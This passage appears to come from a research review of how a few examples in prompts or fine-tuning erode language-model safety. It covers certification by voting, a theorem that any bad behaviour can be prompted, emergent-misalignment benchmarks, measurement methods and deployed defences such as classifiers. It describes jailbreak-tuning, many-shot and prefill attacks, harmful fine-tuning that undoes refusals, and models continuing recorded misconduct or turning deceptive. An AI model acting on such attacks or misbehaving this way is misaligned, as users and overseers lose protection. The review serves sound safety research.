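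Private fine-tuning can reduce accuracy just as much. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-1B on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. Accuracy was 79.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.2 per cent after private fine-tuning with ε = 3. Raising ε to 8 increased accuracy only to 48.3 per cent, even though the guarantee then gives almost no protection against more than one example.

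Preference training may be easier. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary preference training across several model families. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) is closer to the safety question because it considers privacy together with an adversary who corrupts some preference labels. It proves that the error of direct preference optimization with corrupted labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of preferences, as it does with clean labels. This theoretical result limits the harm from someone who marks the worse of two answers as better, but it doesn't cover someone who adds a new request with a harmful answer.

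Like VaultGemma, both papers on preference training use differential privacy to protect the people whose data went into training. None of the three tests whether a model trained this way keeps its refusals after a few harmful examples. That experiment is worth running, because the true effect of ten examples may be far below the bound.

Differential privacy can also apply to a prompt. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) treats the demonstrations as the dataset. Its method generates artificial demonstrations from a private collection, one token at a time, so that no single original has much effect on them. Other methods, which *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews, divide the demonstrations into separate groups, query the model once with each group and combine the answers by a noisy vote. Either approach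 could limit the harm from one bad example in a company's own collection, but wouldn't help against a user who writes the whole prompt, because that user controls every demonstration.

### Guarantees from voting

Voting can give guarantees for training data too, without any noise. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split a training set into separate parts, fine-tune one copy of a model on each part, and let the copies vote on every token. An altered example can affect only the copy that trained on it. If the leading token has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k altered examples cannot change the result as long as:

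V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of 2 is needed because each corrupted copy can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. With 20 copies and a vote of 15 to 5, altering up to four examples cannot change the result. This guarantee is the closest anyone has come to proving a breakdown point for a language model's answers.

To build an assistant that chooses between software tools, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small model on 100 examples each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the assistant choose a different tool. The assistant chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before fine-tuning. But it took 150 seconds to answer on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, because the 500 copies had to run one after another.

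The guarantees were much weaker for preference training on helpfulness and harmlessness, which used 20 copies. With the best voting rule, one altered example provably could not change the first token of any test answer. With nine altered examples, the guarantee held for only 42 to 62 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Even with one altered example, it covered only about the first eight tokens on average. This still has some value, because much of safety training acts on an answer's opening words.

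Voting also worked better in practice than the proofs guaranteed. In one attack, the researchers altered 10 per cent of the preference data to make a model insert a chosen subject into its answers. The attack's worst-case success rate fell from 48.9 per cent against a single model to 5.7 per cent against the 20 copies voting together. These results cover only the fine-tuning data. The copies share a pretrained model, so a fault in pretraining could affect every vote. The proofs also don't extend to harmful prompts.

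### One example that forces any answer

There is an equally exact negative result for prompts. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learn a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y, and in every prompt a hidden rule turns x into y. The network sees M examples and must predict the label for a new list, x_q.

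They proved their theorem for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has a single layer and lacks the softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1. Leaving aside details of scaling, the trained network predicts:

ŷ = (1/M) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · A x_q)

Each example contributes its label, weighted by how similar its x is to the new x. The matrix A is learned in training. According to the theorem, an attacker who replaces any one of the M examples can set the prediction to any number.

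The formula shows why. The other examples contribute a fixed amount, R. The attacker's example adds (1/M) · y_adv · (x_adv · A x_q), so to get the prediction y_bad he solves for his label:

y_adv = M · (y_bad − R) / (x_adv · A x_q)

This works unless the denominator is exactly zero, which has probability zero for randomly drawn lists. Suppose there are four examples with label 2 and all the similarities are 1, so that the prediction is 2. To change the prediction to 100, the attacker replaces one label with 394, since (2 + 2 + 2 + 394)/4 = 100. The attacker can also keep an ordinary label and choose an unusual x. The breakdown point is therefore 1/M, as it is for the mean, because neither the network nor the mean can detect and discard an outlier. Anwar and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, has a similar weakness.

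The theorem doesn't apply directly to a chatbot. It assumes that the attacker can write arbitrarily large numbers, while text comes from a fixed vocabulary. It also assumes that the attacker knows the rest of the prompt and the network's weights. But it shows that a network can learn well from examples and still be completely fragile, because nothing in its ordinary training rewards robustness.

### Training against altered examples

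The researchers also trained larger networks with the same design as GPT-2, on prompts of 40 examples. Altering one x was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, but an attacker who changed only labels generally had to alter several examples.

They then attacked the networks during training, which taught them to give the right answer anyway. Training against three altered examples also gave significant protection against seven. Adding 100,000 steps of this training at the end worked about as well as using it for all 500,000 steps. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly with altered lists and moderately with altered labels.

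This is encouraging, because robust methods for even this simple problem are hard to design by hand. It also resembles the result of training against many-shot jailbreaking, which helped but did not change how fast further demonstrations took effect. Protection that extends from three examples to seven may not extend to seventy. A more basic difference from jailbreaking is that when seven of 40 examples are altered, the other 33 still point to the right answer. Robust statistics generally relies on such an honest majority, but a jailbreak prompt may contain no honest examples.

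Networks built for longer prompts were more robust to a fixed number of altered examples, but about equally vulnerable when a fixed share of the examples was altered.

Evidence on whether deeper networks are more robust is mixed. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that deeper networks were harder to mislead. They repeated a true sentence, that Rafael Nadal is not good at basketball, before asking for his best sport. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, switched from tennis to basketball after two repetitions, a 24-layer version after eight, and a 36-layer version after eleven. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues used true statements, while Anwar's group optimised each example against the network. Depth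 may help against ordinary distractions but not against examples designed to mislead the network.

### Can every behaviour be prompted?

A well-known theorem seems to rule out full robustness to prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if a model has any chance at all of behaving badly, some prompt will make it do so reliably. They treat the model as a mixture of a bad component with weight w and a good one with weight 1 − w. Sentences typical of the bad component are evidence for it, as in the Bayesian account of demonstrations. If each sentence supplies at least β units of evidence on average, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

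length = (1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/η) + log 4)

Here η is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad component. Because the formula contains the logarithm of 1/w, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. For Llama models, the researchers estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With η = 0.1, these estimates give two to seven sentences, even though w is below one in ten million.

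Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The ordinary chat model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times higher for the chat model than for the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

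This theorem assumes that the model has some chance of misbehaving, which is easy to satisfy because nearly every language model gives every possible text some tiny probability. The more demanding assumption is that the model contains a component that stays bad after every possible prompt, and that the model shifts towards this component as evidence accumulates. A model that gives a harmful answer at random once in a million times, whatever the prompt, has some chance of misbehaving, but no prompt can raise that chance. The theorem doesn't apply to that model, or to one that can ignore part of its prompt or return to good behaviour halfway through.

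The theorem also requires the evidence to keep accumulating without limit. It still holds if each new sentence counts for somewhat less than the one before, but not if the total has a ceiling. If the nth demonstration added 1/n² units of evidence, for example, even infinitely many would add only about 1.64, which would raise a 0.1 per cent chance of misconduct to about 0.5 per cent. Such a ceiling is one precise answer to what robustness against prompts of any length would require. Measurements so far suggest that in real models the evidence from each new demonstration falls off more slowly than 1/n², and that the total has no ceiling.

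The theorem is also about a model on its own, with fixed weights, whereas a product can limit the length of prompts, screen them, or check answers before the user sees them. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can find the prompt easily, although the Llama experiment suggests that it wasn't hard for that model.

### Why a model needs to respond to examples

All four definitions apply to useful changes as much as to harmful ones. Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer in a house format that the model would otherwise use 0.1 per cent of the time. If each demonstration had a privacy loss of at most 1, getting the format 90 per cent of the time would take at least seven demonstrations. With a loss of at most 0.1, it would take at least 69, but most developers want to write one or two.

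Limiting the influence of single examples weakens corrections even more, because a correction is usually a single sentence. Suppose a model would suggest a recipe without nuts 20 per cent of the time, and the user mentions a nut allergy. With ε = 1 for that sentence, the chance of a nut-free recipe could rise to 54 per cent at most, so a strict limit would make this model more dangerous. The poor MNLI results above show the same problem in fine-tuning, where limiting the influence of each example also reduces what the model learns from all of them together.

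A model can, however, become firmer about harmful requests without becoming stricter about harmless ones. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to look up safety rules only when a request seemed to need them. For Qwen3-8B, the average safety score rose from 68.9 to 99.0 per cent, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the prompt instead raised safety to 84.2 per cent but more than doubled wrongful refusals. The trained model's scores may be inflated, since the same family of judge models supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The study also didn't test resistance to bad examples.

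### Firm limits and adjustable habits

The obvious compromise is selective robustness, in which examples can change a model's tasks, format and style but not its firm limits. In terms of differential privacy, the inequality would have to hold with a small ε only when S is a kind of misconduct. One example could then strongly affect whether the model writes in prose or bullet points, but barely affect whether it helps to make a weapon.

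*Antibody* (2026) describes an attempt at such robustness for fine-tuning services. Before the customer's data arrive, the developer trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on how it handles a set of harmful samples. During fine-tuning, the method gives less weight to samples that look harmful and more to those that look harmless. The paper reports that this reduced the damage from harmful data and improved learning from the rest. The method offers no guarantee of the kind that differential privacy or voting gives.

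Such a method depends on telling the two kinds of sample apart. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that filters miss disguised harmful examples and don't solve the problem of data that isn't openly harmful. For instance, the ten obedience examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals included no harmful sample that the method could give less weight. The paper therefore favours strengthening the model before anyone fine-tunes it, which doesn't require seeing the fine-tuning data.

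The line between style and limits is also unclear. A novelist may want a villain who gives cruel advice, and a comedy app may want insults. Both requests are about style, but examples written for either could make a general assistant cruel to a lonely user. A list of forbidden subjects isn't enough to separate them, because emergent misalignment can appear in answers about subjects nobody would forbid, such as dinner guests.

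Firm limits would also make a developer's own mistakes harder to correct. A method that protects refusals would resist training meant to stop a model from refusing harmless medical questions. If the developer allows an exception for such repairs, the method must distinguish them from attacks, and both may consist of a few examples in which the model answers something it used to refuse.

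## How can susceptibility to single examples be measured?

The most direct method is to give a model zero, one, two, four and more examples and record how often it misbehaves after each, which produces a dose-response curve. Published curves tend to lack data at or near one example. Anil's figures for Claude 2.0 start at one example, while Dai and Patel tested zero examples and then four.

Two large benchmarks from 2026 don't fill this gap, because they show how far fine-tuning can change a model but not how few examples it takes. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used 1,350 examples in each of their main fine-tuning attacks in *TamperBench*, and Domingues and colleagues required at least 4,000 in EMERGE.

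### Reading a dose-response curve

Liu and colleagues measured curves for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two kinds of demonstration, reckless financial advice and false beliefs. The table shows what percentage of the coherent answers to their broad test questions were misaligned.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
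| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

In a test with two demonstrations, the financial advice would look about twelve times as harmful as the false beliefs, but with 64 it would look less harmful. A useful summary is the number of examples needed to reach a stated failure rate. For a rate of 10 per cent, that number is two or fewer with financial advice and three or four with false beliefs. But the failure rate with financial advice later drops below 10 per cent again, so testers should also publish the full curve of failure rate against number of examples.

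The effect of the first example is best expressed as a change in log odds. If p₀ is the failure rate with no examples and p₁ is the rate with one, then:

change = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Suppose one example raises model A's failure rate from 0.2 to 2 per cent and model B's from 30 to 32 per cent. The increases are about equal in percentage points, but the example multiplies A's odds of failure by about ten and B's by only 1.1, which raises their log odds by 2.32 and 0.09 respectively. In the Bayesian account of demonstrations, the change in log odds is the evidence that the example supplies, so it allows a fair comparison between models that start from different rates.

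The formula fails when a model never misbehaves without examples, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to the counts. No failures in 105 answers then gives log odds of −5.4, and none in 1,000 gives −7.6. Part of the apparent effect therefore depends on how many answers the tester collected before adding the example. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can avoid this problem by measuring how likely a particular harmful answer is, as Anil's group did.

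A tester needs separate curves for harmful requests, questions on the subject of the examples, and unrelated questions to find out how far a change spreads. Near-duplicates among the unrelated questions can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Liu's group sorted their 35 unrelated questions into 16 families of similar questions and gave each family equal weight. The gap between demonstrations and documents was still 27 to 28 percentage points, so it didn't depend on a few similar questions.

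### Typical examples and the worst ones

The measured effect depends heavily on how the examples are chosen. Across Liu's ten random sets of financial advice, the gap ranged from 11 to 41 points. A deliberate search can produce a much larger difference. In an experiment by He and colleagues, cited in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 100 harmless training examples selected for their likely effect on safety led to an attack success rate above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 harmless examples chosen at random.

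The average effect of random examples estimates the risk of accidental damage, such as when a customer uploads ordinary data. The worst case matters more when someone is trying to do damage. Suppose one in every hundred examples can undo a model's training on its own. Testing one random example will miss the problem 99 per cent of the time. Testing 300 raises the chance of finding at least one damaging example to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

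The example that scores worst out of many tends to look worse than it is, because chance variation affects which example scores worst. Testing that example again on new questions removes this bias.

Testers should therefore record how many candidate examples, repetitions, updates and training settings they tried to get a worst-case result. Otherwise, a model whose behaviour shifted with the first example tried would get the same score as one that shifted only with the ten-thousandth.

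### TamperBench

TamperBench, which appeared in February 2026, fixes most of this effort in advance. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues automatically searched 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model useful.

They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These included base models, post-trained models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The nine attacks fall into four groups:

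- Harmless fine-tuning of all the weights or of an adapter, which represents accidental damage.
- Harmful fine-tuning of all the weights, of an adapter, or with data translated into French.
- Three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak.
- An attack that alters the model's internal representation of a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

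The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1, partly on how specific and convincing they are. The attacked model also had to keep at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Without this requirement, the search can select a model that agrees to every request but can do very little. When the search optimised only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

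No model withstood all the attacks. Each model's worst score was above 0.74, and the worst scores of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, scoring 0.82 when all the weights were trained and 0.81 when only an adapter was trained. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores.

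The defences helped little. The best result came from TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering and lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still scored only 24 per cent when the grader ignored format.

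The strength of the attack also affects how effective a defence appears. Hossain's group tested a much weaker attack that used 2 per cent harmful data and at most 64 updates. A tuned version of Booster, which trains a model so that harmful updates have less effect, reduced Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned in this way left a score of at least 0.82.

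A model can also score low because it is weak rather than safe. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two models refused about equally often (12 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively), but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

In a TamperBench side experiment, the best attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored around 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and around 0.7 with 3,000, so adding examples beyond 64 raised the score only slightly. Running the same search with zero, one, four and 16 examples would make TamperBench a test of susceptibility to single examples.

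### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

TamperBench's main score measures only compliance with harmful requests, so it would miss most emergent misalignment. EMERGE, published in 2026, measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues assembled 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour, and excluded any on the same subject as the training data.

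They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control models' scores hardly changed, which suggests that neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself caused the misbehaviour. The exception is insecure code, whose secure counterpart shares fewer than 5 per cent of its prompts.

The score for each behaviour compares the model before and after training:

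shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. On this scale, the same percentage-point increase counts for more if the behaviour was already common. An increase from 60 to 80 per cent is a shift of 0.50, while an increase from 1 to 21 per cent is a shift of 0.20. In log odds, the second increase is larger, at 3.27 compared with 0.98. The choice of scale matters most for deception, which models already showed 46 to 70 per cent of the time before training. Deception had the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets. Domingues's group also give the raw rates, which are a useful check.

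The next table averages the results over all 13 datasets. The last column shows how much the share of coherent answers changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | −14.2 |
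| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.1 |

Susceptibility had no clear relationship with size. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Qwen3.8-27B may be very robust, or the same training may have had less effect on it because it has an unusual architecture and the adapters changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Fine-tuning all its weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

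The researchers also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight open questions from the insecure-code study. The share of misaligned answers correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84) but poorly predicted which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical shares, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero misaligned answers to the eight questions, although their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

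### Why the same model can get different scores

The choice of questions alone can change a result more than threefold. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on hand-picked questions and 6 per cent of the time on questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein built their set of 240 unfinished sentences more systematically. They drew eight categories of misalignment from 13 earlier works and wrote a few sentences for each. A language model then produced variations, which they filtered by hand to 30 per category. They kept the wording neutral so that a violent or deceptive ending would come from the tested model and not from the prompt.

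Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use around 50 questions, and some fewer than ten. Collecting more answers to each question is a poor substitute for more questions, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. If each question gets m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, then n answers are worth about this many independent ones:

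n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With eight questions, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.2, the 800 answers are worth about 38.

Results also vary between training runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 3.06 points more than secure code did in one run and by 4.42 points more in the other, on a ten-point scale. If an effect appears in half of all runs, one run has an even chance of missing it, but the chance that five runs all miss it is only about 3 per cent. EMERGE has one run for each combination of model and dataset, so its confidence intervals don't account for variation between runs.

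The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge and how its scores are counted. Gupta's group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmless statements of unpopular taste in art, music and similar subjects. Between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent of the same answers were rated misaligned, depending on the judge model and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted. For a model trained on a legal dataset, counting those borderline scores raised the rate from 26.9 to 42.0 per cent. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and using the probability-weighted average instead of the most likely score gave 32.7 per cent whether or not borderline scores counted.

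Even a judge that agrees well with people makes errors that matter when misbehaviour is rare. Liu's judge flagged 85.1 per cent of misaligned answers and 1.1 per cent of the others, so a model that never misbehaved would have a measured rate of about 1.1 per cent. A better estimate of the true rate is (q − 0.011) / (0.851 − 0.011), where q is the measured rate. This changes a measured rate of 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent, and 30 per cent to 34.4 per cent.

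Questions can also be faulty even when judges and people agree closely. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, had a reported agreement of 97.1 per cent, but Gupta and colleagues found that 27 scenarios had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed to recognise the deception. Probes of a model's activations are not a safe replacement for a judge either. Two deception probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 per cent of honest answers that involved sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers or an actor reciting a line.

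The harmless data in these experiments also had an effect. With the more stable scoring method, 5.9 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on the unpopular tastes, and 4.5 per cent were misaligned after training on 200 harmless answers about topics such as manure and stool samples. Another group had found 4.0 per cent after training on insecure code, so a rate of about 5 per cent is weak evidence that harmful content was the cause. EMERGE's controls probably changed less because they contained ordinary good answers. As controls, a thorough test would include both good answers to the same prompts and harmless answers that are as odd as the harmful ones.

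Incoherent answers can also distort the rate. In one of Liu's experiments with retrieved documents, 102 of Gemini's 256 answers failed the coherence check, and seven of the remaining 154 were misaligned. The rate is 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers or 2.7 per cent of all answers. It rises to 12.9 per cent if answers that failed the coherence check can also count as misaligned, but this figure may include answers from a model that is broken rather than malicious. Dividing by coherent answers alone is also risky, because the model may become incoherent on some subjects more than others, which changes the mix of questions being compared. Researchers should publish all three figures.

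### What zero failures can prove

A perfect score rules out only failure rates above a certain level. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini a protective system message, it produced no misaligned answers in 105 trials for each attack. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for p:

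p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 105 trials, the limit is 2.8 per cent, or roughly 3/n. Liu's group give 3.5 per cent because they used a stricter interval. At a rate of 2.8 per cent, 100,000 such attacks would succeed 2,800 times. The table shows how many trials without a failure it takes to rule out lower rates with 95 per cent confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
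| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 105 trials used 35 questions three times each, so they weren't fully independent and the true limit is probably higher. The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model that misbehaves only after a particular cue could pass any number of trials that lack that cue.

### Tracing the damage to training examples

If fine-tuning has harmed a model, repeating the fine-tuning without one example can test whether that example was responsible. This usually takes many runs with and without the example, because random variation between runs would otherwise hide most effects of a single example. If the failure rate had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, reliably detecting a 1-point effect would take about 400 runs of each kind.

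Reddy and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing gradients. An example's gradient describes how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that example. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, to reduce the error. Let g_z be the gradient of a training example and g_h the gradient of a harmful answer. One update of size η on the training example then changes the error on the harmful answer by about:

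−η (g_h · g_z)

If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on the example makes the harmful answer more likely. Full gradients would take up too much space, so Reddy's group compressed them and used only the last four blocks of the network. They could then process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

They tried the method on two models that insecure code had made misaligned. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model, where chance is 50 per cent. The method therefore linked the code to unrelated harm quite well in the Mistral model but only weakly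 in the Qwen model. Because it relied on harmful answers from models that were already misaligned, it traced the harm after it had appeared rather than predicting it.

The filtering experiment by Reddy's group gives better evidence that the scores can predict harm. The group ranked the examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe answers. They removed the top 20 per cent and trained three small models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of an automated jailbreak, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the results when a language model read the examples and chose which 20 per cent to remove.

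| Model | All the data | Gradient filter | Filter by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 37 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 41 | 46 |

The rates fell by 7 to 11 percentage points; the paper's figure of up to 22 per cent is the relative reduction. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the examples, so the predictions carried over to other models. But the filter removed about 188,000 examples at once, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single example. The removed examples more often contained failed program runs or arithmetic told as a story, though Reddy's group don't claim that these features caused the harm.

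Sun's vermilion experiments offer the clearest way to predict, before training, how a single text will affect a model. In those experiments, a keyword was more likely to spread to other subjects if it was surprising. Nobody seems to have tested whether surprise also predicts which single example will weaken refusals.

### A test protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods and corrections in these studies. No group has published or run it as a whole.

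1. Before testing, write down the behaviour, the questions, the scoring rule and the failure rates of interest.
2. Test with zero, one, two, four, eight and more examples, and draw separate curves for prompts and for fine-tuning.
3. At each number, use at least ten random sets of examples to estimate the average effect. Then search for the worst set within a fixed budget, and test the winner on new questions.
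4. Record the number of candidates, repetitions, updates and training settings.
5. Repeat each fine-tuning experiment at least five times with different random seeds.
6. Include one control with good answers to the same prompts and another with harmless but equally unusual answers.
7. Measure harmful requests, questions on the subject of the examples, unrelated questions and general ability separately.
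8. Use two judge models, check a sample of their decisions by hand, and count incoherent answers separately.
9. Report the whole curve, the change in log odds from the first example and the number of examples needed to reach each stated failure rate. Where there were no failures, give the highest rate that the test could have missed.

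## Which defences work in deployed models, and where do they fail?

Defences work best when the developer controls the model. A company that runs its model behind an interface can train it to resist bad examples, label the text in its prompts and check its answers. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can also screen the data, restrict the training and test the result. Once the weights are public, the only defences left are those the developer built into them before release.

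Repairs can take surprisingly few examples. One safety example restored the refusals of several fine-tuned models, and 120 to 200 harmless examples almost removed emergent misalignment from GPT-4o. But a repaired model that behaves well on ordinary test questions may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data it was trained on.

### Models behind an interface

A developer can train a model to refuse long prompts full of harmful demonstrations. In the 2024 experiments on Claude 2.0, this raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needed, but each further demonstration was no less effective than before. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-6 Astra seem to resist long attacks better, but the published results don't show whether training on long prompts was the reason.

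Another approach is to mark each part of the prompt so that the model can tell who wrote it. Chat models already receive special markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies and tool results. These markers help only if outsiders can't forge them. If a web page contained a convincing imitation of an earlier reply, the model might mistake it for its own past behaviour.

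Labels help only if the model acts on them, so developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions usually take priority over the user's, and the model should follow instructions in a document or tool result only if someone ranked higher authorises it. This can work very well. In the 2026 tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a system message that called the harmful examples untrusted evidence stopped the misaligned answers.

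The ranking offers no protection when the bad influence comes from the highest-ranked source. GPT-5.5 and several Claude models ignored a record of misconduct until the system prompt told them to stay consistent with it, after which they nearly always continued the misconduct. Training a model to put the system prompt first may make this failure more likely. A badly chosen sample dialogue from the developer poses the same problem.

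Classifiers are separate models that check the request, the answer or both, and block what they classify as harmful. An output classifier can check the answer without processing the attacker's demonstrations, so its check is the same whether there was one example or 200. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, input and output classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computation by about 24 per cent.

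However, a classifier detects only the kinds of harm its developer had in mind. It may block instructions for a weapon but pass an answer typical of emergent misalignment, such as one telling a lonely person to cut off their family. Attackers can also keep adapting. Automated searches still succeeded about one time in ten against Anthropic's models in the 2026 tests by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

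A provider that serves a model through an interface can also withdraw a feature, which it can't do for a model that people run on their own machines. Anthropic no longer lets developers write the beginning of the model's reply for its newer models. Whatever the motive, this stops an attacker from starting a harmful answer for the model to continue.

### Which companies still offer fine-tuning?

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that researchers used for many of the fine-tuning experiments on GPT models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, new users can no longer join. OpenAI's published timeline shows that in May 2026 the company excluded organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

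Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. The timeline gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considers hosted fine-tuning impossible to secure.

OpenAI's minimum of ten training examples does not stop attackers, since ten were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest it also screens the data and tests the finished model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer objects that OpenAI rejected apparently harmless training files as unsafe. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same data and settings had passed before. A reply says OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring.

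These reports come from customers and show that a false alarm can leave a customer unable to use a model after paying for the data and training, but they don't show how many harmful models the checks catch. Researchers can sometimes get permission to bypass the checks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, thank OpenAI for access to fine-tuning without safety filters through its programme for researchers.

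In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft described similar checks for its Azure service. If the training data contain harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and Azure tells the customer which categories of harm it found. If the data pass, Azure tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft may have changed these checks since then.

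*Antibody* names Mistral as another company that offers fine-tuning. Tinker, which gives customers more control over training, was also available in 2026. Dubiński's group used it to train DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Screening the data and testing the result

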